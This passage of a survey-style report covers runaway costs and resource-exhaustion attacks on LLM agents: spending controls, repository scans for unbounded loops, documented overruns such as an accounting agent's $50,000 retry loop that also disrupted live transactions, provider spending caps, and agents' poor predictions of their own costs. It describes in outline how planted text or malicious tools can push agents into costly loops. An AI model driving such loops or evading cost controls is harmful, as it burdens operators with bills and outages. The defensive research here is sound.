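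At the middle setting, the growth control wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. But these runs averaged about three turns, so they are weak evidence about long tasks. In a test of 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps, the tool-use control interrupted every one at the sixth turn.

They then changed that control to stop a session after a long series of calls only if the history was also growing suspiciously. The new version interrupted none of the 60 tasks, and the four controls together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the 10-cent spending cap now cut off 7 of the legitimate tasks.

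### Spending tied to verified progress

To reduce these interruptions, the researchers let an agent earn a larger budget. It started with 10 cents, and the host raised the limit to 13 cents after seven of ten milestones and to 16 cents after all ten. The host checked each milestone against known correct results, and claims of progress from the agent or a tool didn't count.

On 24 tasks, they compared this policy with a fixed 10-cent cap, using Mistral Small 4 with the other three controls turned off.

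| | Fixed cap | Budget tied to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the spending limit before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Tool failures | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost per session | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |
| Total cost divided by tasks completed | 18.3 cents | 12.3 cents |

The larger budget cost more per session but less per completed task, because the fixed cap often stopped an agent after it had spent most of the money.

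The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking progress, because the more successful policy could spend up to 60% more. The researchers did not test a fixed 16-cent cap, which might have allowed as many tasks to finish. The checks should be more useful against an attacker, because an agent that makes no progress is still limited to 10 cents, but the test included only honest tasks and didn't measure that benefit.

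The order of the runs also affected the results. The researchers ran every task under both policies, varying which went first. Under the fixed cap, 4 of 12 tasks finished when it went first and 9 of 12 when it went second, probably because the second run cost less by reusing cached text. Under the progress policy, 11 of 12 tasks finished in either position. Much of the progress policy's advantage therefore depended on whether the cache was already filled, and an operator who sets a cap in dollars should test it with an empty cache.

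In a smaller test on another service, agents with the progress-based budget completed 9 of 12 tasks, and the spending limit did not interrupt any runs. The researchers calculated that a fixed 10-cent cap would have let 7 of the same runs finish.

All of these tasks had milestones that software could check exactly. A programming task might offer a similar measure, such as the number of tests passed. But an agent researching an open question may read for an hour before it produces anything a program can verify, and by then it could have used up its starting budget.

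### A scan of 3,830 public repositories

The researchers also looked for the four kinds of control in 3,830 public code repositories for MCP tool servers and the software that connects them to agents. They found signs of at least one kind in 71 repositories, or 1.9%. Of these, 67 had only one kind, and none had all four.

The scan searched source code in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go for text patterns associated with each control. The researchers manually checked 20 repositories where the scan had found a control and 20 where it had found none, and agreed with the result every time. They also looked more closely at 80 repositories without a match and found no controls that the scan had missed.

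These checks show the scan classified the code reasonably well, but a control can exist outside that code. An operator might set a limit in a private configuration file, a gateway between the agent and the model, or an account with the model provider. A matching line of code also doesn't prove that a limit is active or strict enough to help.

The scan also looked at tool servers and connecting software, but the researchers argue that the controls belong in the host. Only the host has access to the task, the whole history and the authorised budget before it makes another call. The low figure shows that tool servers seldom limit these costs, but it doesn't measure how many agents run without limits. For example, a developer who set the spending cap in Anthropic's agent toolkit would have a control that the scan was not designed to find.

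## Agents that ran away with no attacker, and what they cost

Agents can also run up large bills when nobody attacks them. A tool may fail the same way every time, or a program may reject every reply the model writes, and the software around the model keeps trying. An attacker could trigger the same failures deliberately, and some of these accidents produced real bills, which laboratory attacks do not.

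### Loops that only the model can end

*Persistent Billable State* looked for spending controls in public code, and Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for the loops that such controls are supposed to stop. They define an infinite agentic loop as one in which an agent repeatedly calls models, tools or other agents and no effective limit ends the cycle. Such a loop may still end by itself after a few rounds, but nothing in the software guarantees that.

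Their main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. One part of its code lets a model search the web:

1. The software sends the conversation to the model.
2. The model's reply comes with a label that shows why the model stopped writing.
3. If the label shows that the model wants a web search, the software adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and goes back to step 1.
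4. If the label shows that the reply is complete, the loop ends.

The label depends on the model's output, so the model determines when the loop ends. The published code doesn't limit the number of searches or the time they take, and each search lengthens the conversation sent to the model. If the model calls any tool other than web search, the code resends the conversation unchanged, so the model may well make the same call again.

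Other loops start when software tries to correct a model's mistake. LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and asks again whenever it can't read the plan or rejects it. A model that repeats the same formatting error could keep the loop going. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by telling the model to write a real one, with no limit on how often it does this.

A limit can also fail because it covers only part of a loop. Suppose one agent writes a report, a second agent checks it, and the software restarts the writer whenever the checker rejects the result. A limit of 10 turns per writing session doesn't restrict the number of sessions, so 50 rejected reports could take 500 writing turns, plus the checker's own calls. Agent frameworks, the ready-made software on which developers build agents, commonly offer step limits, but the developer has to apply one to the whole cycle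 of writing and checking.

### How common the loops are

Hou and colleagues examined 6,549 public Python projects built with eight common frameworks. Their program, IAL-Scan, traced the possible paths through each project's code and found 340 suspected loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then filtered out the less convincing ones, leaving 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those examined.

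| What repeats | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejected result | 17 |
| Tool calls requested by the model | 16 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 |
| Steps in a fixed workflow | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
| Other cycles of delegation or checking | 5 |

The earlier scan found spending controls in only 1.9% of repositories, but it covered mostly different software. IAL-Scan reported a project only if it found a specific cycle that could repeat expensive work, and it counted a framework's default limit as protection. A project with no spending cap may therefore not be among the 47.

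The 0.7% is also an undercount. When Hou and colleagues reviewed alerts from two other detection methods, they found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. The GPT-5.5 filter was inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs on the same projects. IAL-Scan leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons visible only in the text they write.

However, the researchers confirmed the loops by reading code, not by observing one run away. They judged that 65 of the 68 could run up model charges, but such code may run thousands of times a day without trouble if the model normally stops after one search. The figures count projects that depend on the model to stop, whether or not they have ever received an unexpected bill.

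### Agents that fill their own memory or disk

A loop can exhaust the machine an agent runs on as well as its owner's credit. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, tested 20 popular open-source agents with a tool called AgentDoS, which looks for requests that use up memory or disk space. They found 36 flaws in 16 of the agents. Fifteen of the flaws have since been added to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

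The flaws differ in how long the agent keeps stored data. Some data lasts for only one request, so that request alone must store enough to exhaust the machine. Other data builds up over the many messages of a conversation, or stays until a person deletes it. In one agent, a 30-second timeout limited each downloaded file to about 300 megabytes, but the agent never deleted the files, so 34 downloads would fill a machine with 10 gigabytes of free disk space.

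Luo and colleagues assumed an attacker who sends requests through an agent's public web page, and they gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required, so a larger machine would take longer to fill. But the agents fail to clean up stored data whoever sends the requests, so an ordinary user who asked for enough literature reviews could eventually fill the same disk. In the five best-known agents, 38% of the places where the code kept data indefinitely stored files that a tool had fetched, and the other 62% stored records for the developers, such as logs.

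Luo and colleagues argue that attacks on the model itself are unlikely to affect an agent's other users much, because most agents rent their models from large providers that isolate customers from each other. Their argument is about whether the agent stays available, and whoever rents the model must still pay the provider's bill.

The two studies also show why one kind of test isn't enough. AgentDoS found no flaw in the Bisheng platform, where IAL-Scan found the web-search loop.

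### Sixty-three overruns in public bug reports

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) looked for real cases of agents overspending among problems that users and developers had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Khan chose 21 projects with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Each project also had to offer a budget or token limit, or have a report whose title mentioned overspending. Khan found the candidates by searching for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "budget".

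The resulting catalogue has 110 entries. Khan classes 63 as confirmed overruns that users experienced. Another 28 are cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken, 14 are requests for a limit, and 5 are borderline. Khan grouped the causes of all 110:

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that the software reported wrongly or not at all | 22 |
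| Prompts that grow too large | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No spending limit available | 12 |
| Work divided among several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

About a quarter of the entries are therefore retry loops, and many of the others involve other kinds of overspending. In one project, an extra model that summarised an agent's activity read up to 2 million tokens in a single call. At GPT-6 Sol's input price, a call of that size would cost $4 before any surcharge for long prompts.

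The grouping by cause is only a rough guide. When a second person sorted the entries independently, the two agreed only moderately on the causes, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more (0.84) on the simpler question of whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a statement by a maintainer or a feature request.

Most of the documented losses are modest. The largest, about $2,150, came from a single user and makes up most of the catalogue's total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because the step that compresses a long history got stuck in a loop. At least ten other reports described the same pattern. Each compression attempt costs money, so repeated attempts can cost more than leaving the history uncompressed.

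Developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case in which a fix came before at least one user had paid.

### Why the catalogue gives no rate

The catalogue can't be used to calculate a rate of overruns because it doesn't count the agents or tasks that could have overrun. Khan also picked the projects partly because people had complained about costs there, so finding overruns in all 21 doesn't show how many other projects have them. Khan acknowledges this and claims only that the problem recurs.

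The sample also leaves out closed products and companies that dealt with their bills privately, and some users may never have noticed a small overrun. Popular projects attract more reports because more people use them, so the 33 entries from the LangChain family of frameworks don't show that they are worse than a project with two entries.

Khan tried to reduce the bias by taking 20 other projects ranked by popularity, whether or not anyone had complained about costs. Khan read 186 reports from these projects and found possible overruns or requests for limits in 12 of the 20. This is better evidence that the problem is widespread, but only one person classified the reports, and a single report was enough to count a project with thousands of users.

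The catalogue also cannot show whether overruns are increasing. It has 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024, 52 from 2025 and 15 from the first months of 2026, but the number of people using agents grew over the same period. The 2026 dates are also puzzling, because 109 of the entries came from two rounds of searching that Khan places in the summer and autumn of 2025.

### A budget that agents can't copy

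Khan's proposed remedy is software that makes an agent reserve money before spending it. Before each model call, the software estimates the most the call could cost and subtracts that amount from the budget, or refuses the call if too little remains. After the call, it returns any unspent money to the budget.

This becomes difficult when several agents share a budget. Suppose three agents check the balance at the same moment, and each finds enough money for its own call. All three proceed and together exceed the budget. A programmer can prevent this with a lock that lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money, but may forget to add it.

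Khan wrote the software in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can track which part of a program owns each value. The budget has one owner and can't be copied. To share it, the program has to split it into smaller budgets, after which the original no longer exists. If a programmer tries to give the same budget to two agents, the compiler rejects the program before any agent runs.

Khan tested the idea with three agents working at once and ran each arrangement 30 times. The amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23, but the software reserved 31 to be safe.

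| Arrangement | Budget | Agents that ran | Average spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The lock prevented overspending as well as Rust did. The agents also got more work done with the lock when the budget was smaller, because splitting 60 three ways left each agent with 20, too little for any call. Rust's advantage is that a programmer can't accidentally leave out the protection. A single agent doesn't have to share its budget, and Khan found that a four-line Python counter worked just as well in that case.

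Cautious estimates can also block tasks that the budget would have covered. In a trial with a working Rust framework, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a budget of 5 cents. The software allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, although the agent had spent only about 4 cents. At the average cost of the completed tasks, the remaining money would have paid for about five more.

The remedy also applies to few of the agents in the catalogue, since none of the 21 projects' frameworks is written in Rust. Khan treats the method as only a backup for reasoning models, arguing that an output limit may not cover their hidden reasoning. OpenAI's limit does cover it, as the full charge for an empty reply showed, so the objection doesn't apply equally to every provider.

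### The accounting agent and its $50,000 bill

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security business, describes a much larger loss than any in Khan's catalogue. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the report for the trade site Help Net Security. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details second-hand, citing both.

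According to Churchill, an international financial company had an agent that looked for and corrected discrepancies in its accounts. The agent's formatting tool failed on a damaged record with an empty value. The agent kept trying to correct the problem and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. The cloud charges came to about $50,000. Nobody had attacked the agent or planted text for it to read.

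This is a loop, and the money was only part of the harm. The agent could read and change the company's billing databases, and its repeated attempts disrupted live transactions. A spending limit would have reduced the number of attempts, but even the first few could have altered a record. Churchill recommends that such an agent propose corrections for a person or a second check to apply.

The figures work out to an average of at most about $3.33 per call and a rate of more than four calls per second. If each call took 30 seconds, about 125 would have been running at once, so the agent probably made many calls in parallel, unless they were very short. The $50,000 may include services other than a language model, since Churchill describes it only as cloud charges.

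### Overspending without a proven loop

An agent can also overspend by doing a task once in an expensive way. InfoQ (2026) describes an agent that set out to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists use to experiment with internet routing. The agent used far larger cloud machines than the job needed, and they cost $6,531 in 24 hours. A limit on model calls might not have helped, because rented machines are billed by the hour even if the agent makes no further calls.

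Sometimes a person keeps the work going. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, told Lichtenberg (2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*) that he had spent a weekend programming with Claude. At dinner, he checked a usage page and found that the session had cost $1,000. He had set his prepaid account to charge his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out.

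Jenkins blamed some of the waste on the agent's mistakes and some on his own habit of approving one suggestion after another until the project had gone somewhere he didn't want. The session was interactive, and he doesn't describe a loop that ran without him. But the payment setting would have mattered just as much in such a loop. A prepaid balance normally sets a hard limit because the work stops when the money runs out, and automatic refilling removed that limit.

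A company can exceed its AI budget through ordinary use, without any single task going wrong. Lichtenberg cites reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months and that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without usage caps. These sums are far larger than the accounting agent's cost, but they are poor evidence about runaway agents because they cover many people's work, some of it presumably useful.

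### What made one bill larger than another

The cost of a loop depends on three things:

loss ≈ price per call × calls per hour × hours until someone or something stops it

For the accounting agent, this is roughly $3.33 × 15,000 × 1, or $50,000. The next table varies each number while holding the other two fixed.

| Change | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| Each call costs 10 cents | $1,500 |
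| The agent makes one call every 10 seconds | $1,200 |
| The loop stops after 5 minutes | $4,200 |

An agent that made its calls one at a time would have taken almost two days to spend the same amount, and someone would probably have noticed by then. Parallel calls made the loss possible within an hour, so a limit on simultaneous calls might have helped as much as a cheaper model.

In many loops the price per call also rises as the history grows, so an estimate based on the first few calls would be too low.

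The speed of spending varies widely across the real cases. The table spreads the cost of the programming weekend over 48 hours, although the sessions were presumably shorter.

| Case | Proven loop | Cost | Time | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | Yes | About $50,000 | Under 1 hour | At least about $50,000 |
| DN42 scan | No | $6,531 | 24 hours | $272 |
| Programming weekend | No | $1,000 | A weekend | $21 |
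| Claude Code user | Yes | $235 | 4 days | $2.45 |

The accounting agent spent money about 20,000 times as fast as the Claude Code user's agent. Someone who checked the bill every morning would have caught the Claude Code loop after about $59, but would have found out about the accounting agent's loop long after it had finished.

Even automatic billing alerts can be too slow. InfoQ reports that Amazon's cloud service records the start of a machine or a call to a model within minutes, but the cost may not appear in the billing data until a day later. Budget controls that rely on this data can let spending continue for hours. An alert on the activity itself would arrive sooner, though someone would still have to act on it. At the accounting agent's average rate, taking ten minutes to respond would cost more than $8,000.

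Slow spending is harder to notice. An extra $2.45 an hour looks like normal use of a coding agent, so the user may have no reason to investigate until the monthly bill arrives. A fast loop is easier to spot but leaves much less time to stop it.

### Whether attackers have caused such bills

None of the four bills in the last table came from an attack. The attack studies in earlier sections measured costs in the researchers' own tests, so they don't show what a real victim paid either.

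The documented deliberate attacks with known costs involve stolen access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who run models on other companies' accounts. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. These criminals want to use or sell the access, so the victim's bill is a side effect, whereas in an exhaustion attack the victim's own agent does useless work.

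An operator might not recognise such an attack. If a tool keeps returning an error, the bill looks the same whether the tool is broken or its owner wants the agent to keep trying. To tell the difference, the operator would need a record of what the tool returned, and perhaps the server's code. A user who lost $200 to a malicious tool could easily report the loss as a bug.

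## Limits on tokens, steps, time and money

A hard limit stops a task at a set number of tokens, steps, minutes or dollars, even if the operator can't tell whether a tool is broken or malicious. The table shows what a limit at each level restricts and what it doesn't restrict.

| Limit on | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per reply | Reasoning and answer in one model call | Input, and the number of calls |
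| Reasoning effort | Nothing strictly, though it lowers typical use | Inputs that make the model reason at length anyway |
| Steps per task | Rounds of an agent's loop | Several calls within one round |
| Elapsed time | How long a task can run | Calls made in parallel |
| Spending per task | The cost of one run | The number of runs |
| Spending per user | One person's use | An attacker with many accounts |
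| Spending per customer account | The whole bill for the period | Which user or task caused it |

### Limits on a reply and hints to the model

A maximum output length is dependable because the provider's software counts the tokens and cuts the reply off. By contrast, OpenAI's five effort levels for GPT-6 Astra, from low to max, change how much the model tends to reason without capping it. In the OverThink tests, o1 still wrote almost 5,000 reasoning tokens per attacked question at its lowest effort setting.

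Some older models accept a separate limit on reasoning tokens, but they can exceed it when they use tools. AWS's *Extended thinking* explains that when Claude 4 models reason between tool calls, the limit becomes the entire context window of 200,000 tokens. A developer who set a limit of 10,000 tokens could in principle pay for 20 times that much reasoning.

For long agent tasks, Anthropic also offers the task budgets mentioned earlier. The developer sets how many tokens the whole task may use, and the model sees a running countdown, which helps it finish in an orderly way, for instance by summarising what it has found. The model can exceed this budget, because the only token limit the service enforces is the maximum length of each reply.

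A task budget also counts each piece of text only once, so it leaves out the cost of rereading that text on later calls. In the earlier example of 50 calls, it would count 49,000 tokens of tool results, while the bill would cover more than 1.3 million input tokens.

### Limiting what enters a stage or what leaves it

Where a limit is placed matters as much as its size. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work entering a resource-intensive stage, from emission caps, which limit only the results leaving it. An emission cap protects the next stage, but the resource-intensive stage may already have done all its work.

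A popular version of the YOLO object detection software caps its output at 300 objects per image by default. When researchers lowered the cap to 10, four attacks that had produced 152 to 300 boxes produced only 6 to 8. However, the software applies the cap after removing duplicate boxes, which is the step these attacks overload, so the result doesn't show that the detector ran any faster. A cap of 10 would also discard real objects on a crowded street.

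TrackShield, a defence against SlowTrack, caps how many tracks and new detections enter each matching step, where the tracker compares them. Under attack, these caps alone reduced tracking time from 140 milliseconds to 12.6, and removing likely phantom tracks as well reduced it to 6.3. The caps can't reduce work that happens before them. In a test with a tracker that also recognises objects by their appearance, recognition came before the caps and took 10.85 of the total 10.94 seconds.

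A maximum output length limits the computation a language model uses to generate a response, because each output token takes one pass through the model. It doesn't limit the computation used to process the prompt.

The same distinction applies when an agent delegates part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. If the main agent asks for a summary of at most 500 tokens, the sub-agent might still read and write a million tokens before producing it. Only a limit on the sub-agent's total token use would bound that work.

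### Twenty steps of 8,000 tokens

Suppose an operator allows an agent 20 steps, with one model call per step and at most 8,000 output tokens per call. At the price Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, $40 per million output tokens, the largest possible output bill is

20 × 8,000 × $40/1,000,000 = $6.40

The same limits would allow $8.00 of spending on GPT-6 Astra but $1.60 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose output costs $10 per million tokens according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

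Input costs extra. If everything the agent writes stays in its history, the input to the 20 calls will include a total of 1.52 million tokens of its earlier output. On Fable 5.2, that would add $12.16 without caching or about $1.80 with perfect caching, excluding the original prompt and the tool results.

Retries and sub-agents multiply these amounts when each has its own allowance:

output bill ≤ price per token × tokens per step × steps × agents × attempts

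| Arrangement | Agents per attempt | Attempts | Largest output bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no retries | 1 | 1 | $6.40 |
| The software restarts a failed task up to three times | 1 | 4 | $25.60 |
| The agent can also start five sub-agents | 6 | 4 | $153.60 |
| Each sub-agent can start five more | 31 | 4 | $793.60 |

No agent in the table exceeds 20 steps or 8,000 tokens per step. The last bill is still 124 times the first because nothing limits the task as a whole. Hou and colleagues found a similar problem in agent code, where limits were misplaced.

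A shared budget closes most of this gap. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes an optional dollar cap on the combined spending of all the agents in one session on its managed service. The service checks total spending before each model call and lets calls in progress finish, so each agent can overshoot by at most one call. Six agents with a $6.40 cap could together exceed it by up to $1.92 of output.

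However, the cap applies to each session separately. When a developer sets up an agent to run repeatedly, each run gets a new budget, so four attempts in separate sessions could still cost $25.60 plus the overshoot.

Docker's agent software also makes sub-agents share a budget across a session. But it keeps the running totals in memory, so they reset to zero if the server restarts, even when the agent resumes an old conversation. Software that restarts the server when an agent gets stuck would therefore give that agent its full budget again.

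Docker's time limit adds up the time that all agents spend working, so it is stricter than an ordinary timeout when agents run in parallel. Six agents working at once for ten minutes would use an hour of the allowance. An ordinary one-hour timeout would have done little to limit the accounting agent's $50,000 bill, which it ran up in less than an hour.

### Which controls stop the work

Providers use terms like "budget" and "limit" for some controls that stop requests and others that only send an email. The table compares the main controls, based on Anthropic's two guides, OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Google's *Billing* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

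| Control | What it covers | Applies automatically | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Project or organisation, monthly | No | A notification; requests continue |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Project or organisation, monthly | No | Requests fail |
| OpenAI usage limit | Organisation, monthly | Yes | Requests fail |
| Anthropic task budget | One agent task | No | The model should wrap up, but may continue |
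| Anthropic session budget | One agent session | No | The session pauses |
| Gemini project cap | One project, monthly | No | Requests stop, after a delay of about 10 minutes |
| Gemini account cap | All of a customer's projects, monthly | Yes | Service pauses until the next month |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project, monthly | No | New requests stop |

The two limits that apply automatically depend on the customer's usage tier, so they reflect how much the provider will let the customer spend, not what a particular project should cost.

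None of these spending controls stops spending at exactly the chosen amount. OpenAI and Google both warn that requests can continue while their systems update, and Google charges customers for the excess. Google also warns that long agent sessions may exceed a project's cap. This is a serious gap for an operator who needs the cap to stop long-running loops.

Google Cloud's spending caps became generally available in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026), but they cover only four services. They don't stop fixed charges for storage and other resources that stay switched on, and a cap on one service doesn't affect another.

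A provider can also change how a control works without changing its name. Willison (2024) welcomed an OpenAI project limit that rejected requests once spending passed it, because a public demonstration could no longer bankrupt its owner. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes later wording under which requests continued "without interruption" after the project reached its monthly budget. Baker (2026) reports in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* that OpenAI removed its hard limits earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. A developer who set a limit in 2024 and never checked it again may have had only an alert for part of that time.

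Companies can also limit each employee's spending. Anthropic's gateway for company accounts offers daily, weekly and monthly caps, but none applies unless an administrator sets it. A cap on a group applies to each member separately, so a company that gave 500 developers a cap of $100 a day could still spend $50,000 in one day.

Data on ordinary use can help in setting a spending cap. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in large companies at about $13 per developer per active day, with 90% of users below $30. A $30 daily cap would stop many expensive loops early, but it would also interrupt some of the remaining 10% during useful work.

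### A $7 budget and an $18,000 bill

Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had set a Google Cloud budget of A$10, about $7. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that he woke up to charges of A$25,672.86, about $18,400. Index.vn dates the case to April 2026.

Davies says the attacker didn't steal the key that authorises charges to the account. Months earlier, Davies had published an app from Google's AI Studio at a public web address. The attacker found the address and sent it more than 60,000 requests, and Google's software signed each one with Davies's key. Some requests went to an image model, so the attacker may have wanted the output rather than to cause damage. A spending limit would have worked the same way in either case.

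The A$10 budget only triggered an alert. By the time Davies saw it the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to a credit card. Another A$15,000 in charges came through while Davies was talking to customer support.

The account also had a monthly cap of $2,000. But when the attacker's requests helped push spending past $1,000, Google automatically moved the account to the next tier, where the cap is at least $20,000. If the original cap had stayed in place, the bill would have been about a ninth as large, apart from any overshoot.

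Google still upgrades customers automatically once they have paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed since their first payment. An established account may meet these conditions in the middle of an attack. A cap therefore limits a customer's bill only to the highest amount the cap can reach without the customer's approval.

Google had announced project caps the month before, on 16 March. Stephen and Babar (2026) say in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that these caps stay in place until the customer changes them and apply regardless of tier. If the attacker spent the money evenly over eight hours, a ten-minute delay in enforcing a cap would have let about $380 through, which is more than 50 times Davies's budget but only about 2% of the actual bill.

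Davies needed several days to reach a person at Google. Tom's Hardware reports that Google seems to have waived the charge. The bank credited back the payments that had gone through. Google therefore probably bore the cost, but a customer can't count on that, and Davies had to deal with the debt in the meantime.

New Gemini customers now normally pay in advance. Automatic refilling, which removed the limit in Jenkins's case, is optional, and customers can set a monthly maximum for it.

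### How well agents predict their own costs

Setting a limit would be easier if an agent could predict how much it would need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each agent's work without enforcing a budget. Then they replayed the record up to each step and asked the model either to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or to state that it could no longer finish.

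The table shows the results for software repairs. The last column covers only tasks the agent went on to complete.

| Model | Tasks completed | Ranges that contained the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% |

Even the best result was below half. GPT-5.2 Instant seems to have done well partly by giving wide ranges, since Opus came first on a score that penalised wide ranges. A wide range is more likely to contain the true value but is less useful for setting a budget.

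In all four settings, all five models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and usually gave a warning only in the last fifth. On the search questions, three models never correctly predicted that a run would fail.

The warnings were still of some use. Lin and colleagues saved 28 to 64% of the tokens on failed runs by stopping agents that predicted failure, but this lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A warning in the last fifth of a run can save only about a fifth of its tokens, so the larger savings must come from runs in which the model predicted failure earlier.

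An operator would also have to pay for the predictions, because asking for one at every step adds a model call that rereads the history. In the warehouse simulation, a simple calculation that assumed spending would continue at its average rate so far was often as accurate as asking the model.

Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether it could still finish from 25.5% to about 90%, but afterwards its cost ranges contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

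None of these tests included an attack. A tool that keeps reporting that a job is nearly done would probably distort the agent's estimate as well as its actions. The estimate can help an agent stop early, but separate software has to enforce the limit. AWS advises developers to enforce cost controls outside the agent's own loop, so that manipulated prompts can't make the agent bypass them.

### When the limit itself denies service

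A hard limit prevents a large bill by stopping tasks before they finish. This reduces the harm from an attacker who wants to run up costs, but it may help one who wants to stop the service. If a project has a monthly cap of $100, for example, 100 attacked tasks at $1 each will shut it down. If this happens on the second of the month, the service could be unavailable for four weeks.

The operator can restore service sooner, but a Google Cloud cap that has been lifted manually won't trigger again that month unless the operator also raises the amount. Otherwise, an attacker who is still active could keep running up charges with no limit from that cap.

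Account-wide limits spread the damage to other projects. When a prepaid Gemini balance reaches zero, every project that draws on it stops at once, so a loop in a test project could disable a company's public website. Separate caps on each project would contain the loss if they add up to less than the balance.

Hard limits can also malfunction and interrupt honest work. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini customer complained that Google had blocked all requests for more than 15 hours, although the spending page showed only ¥9,089 of a ¥20,000 cap. The complaint is unresolved, and we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

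Legitimate tasks vary so much in difficulty that any cap low enough to stop most waste will also stop some unusually hard legitimate tasks, even when it works correctly. Operators can reduce this harm in three ways.

**Per-user quotas** keep one customer from using up the shared allowance. They work well against an attacker who sends compute-heavy prompts from a single account, as in ReasoningBomb. They help less against text planted in a page, because the extra work counts against the quota of the innocent user who opened it. An attacker with many accounts also gets a separate quota for each one.

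Gu and colleagues describe a test of the last problem, in which small devices sent difficult images to a shared cloud model and an attacker used many false identities. Quotas for each sender and priority for verified customers protected those customers, but did not limit the total work from everyone else. Adding an overall cap on unverified senders reduced the delay for the slowest 1% of honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. It did so largely by rejecting more legitimate unverified requests, 52.1% of them compared with 2.8% before the cap.

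**Staged approval** lets an agent spend a small amount before a person decides whether it should continue. Anthropic's session budgets suit this because a session that reaches its limit keeps its history and files, and resumes when someone raises the limit. Microsoft describes a stricter arrangement for its Azure cloud, in which a budget alert runs a script that switches off access to the model, and a person must review the case before running another script to restore access.

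Requiring a person's approval can delay the work, since an agent that pauses at midnight may wait until morning. It also provides little protection if the person approves every request out of habit. The decision is easier if the person can see what the agent has achieved as well as what it has spent. The budgets described earlier, which are tied to verified progress, automate part of this decision.

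**A graceful fallback** provides reduced service instead of none. AWS suggests slowing an agent down in stages before cutting it off. An agent could also switch to a cheaper model, or stop and report what it has finished. Anthropic's countdown helps here because it gives the model its remaining budget, so the model can write a summary before a hard limit interrupts it. But Anthropic doesn't offer task budgets in the managed service that has session budgets, so developers can't use both there.

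Fallbacks can reduce accuracy. In the cloud test, devices whose requests the service rejected used their own smaller model, and the estimated accuracy for honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. An attacker may also try to trigger the fallback deliberately. Gu and colleagues give the example of safety software that declines to answer when it can't verify a result. Someone who can trigger that refusal at will can deny the service without using much computation.

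## Detecting useless reasoning and loops while they run

A hard limit stops a difficult proof and a pointless loop at the same number of tokens, so researchers have built detectors to tell useful work from waste while a model or agent is still running. They first had to account for the large amount of reasoning that models waste even when nobody attacks them.

### Where the answer was already right

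To measure overthinking, researchers record a model's complete reasoning trace on a question and cut it off at successive points. At each cut, they make the model answer immediately from the reasoning so far. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the model's answers after each of six steps are 7, 12, 12, 12, 9 and 9. The model had the right answer after the second step, so the next two steps were unnecessary, and the fifth replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

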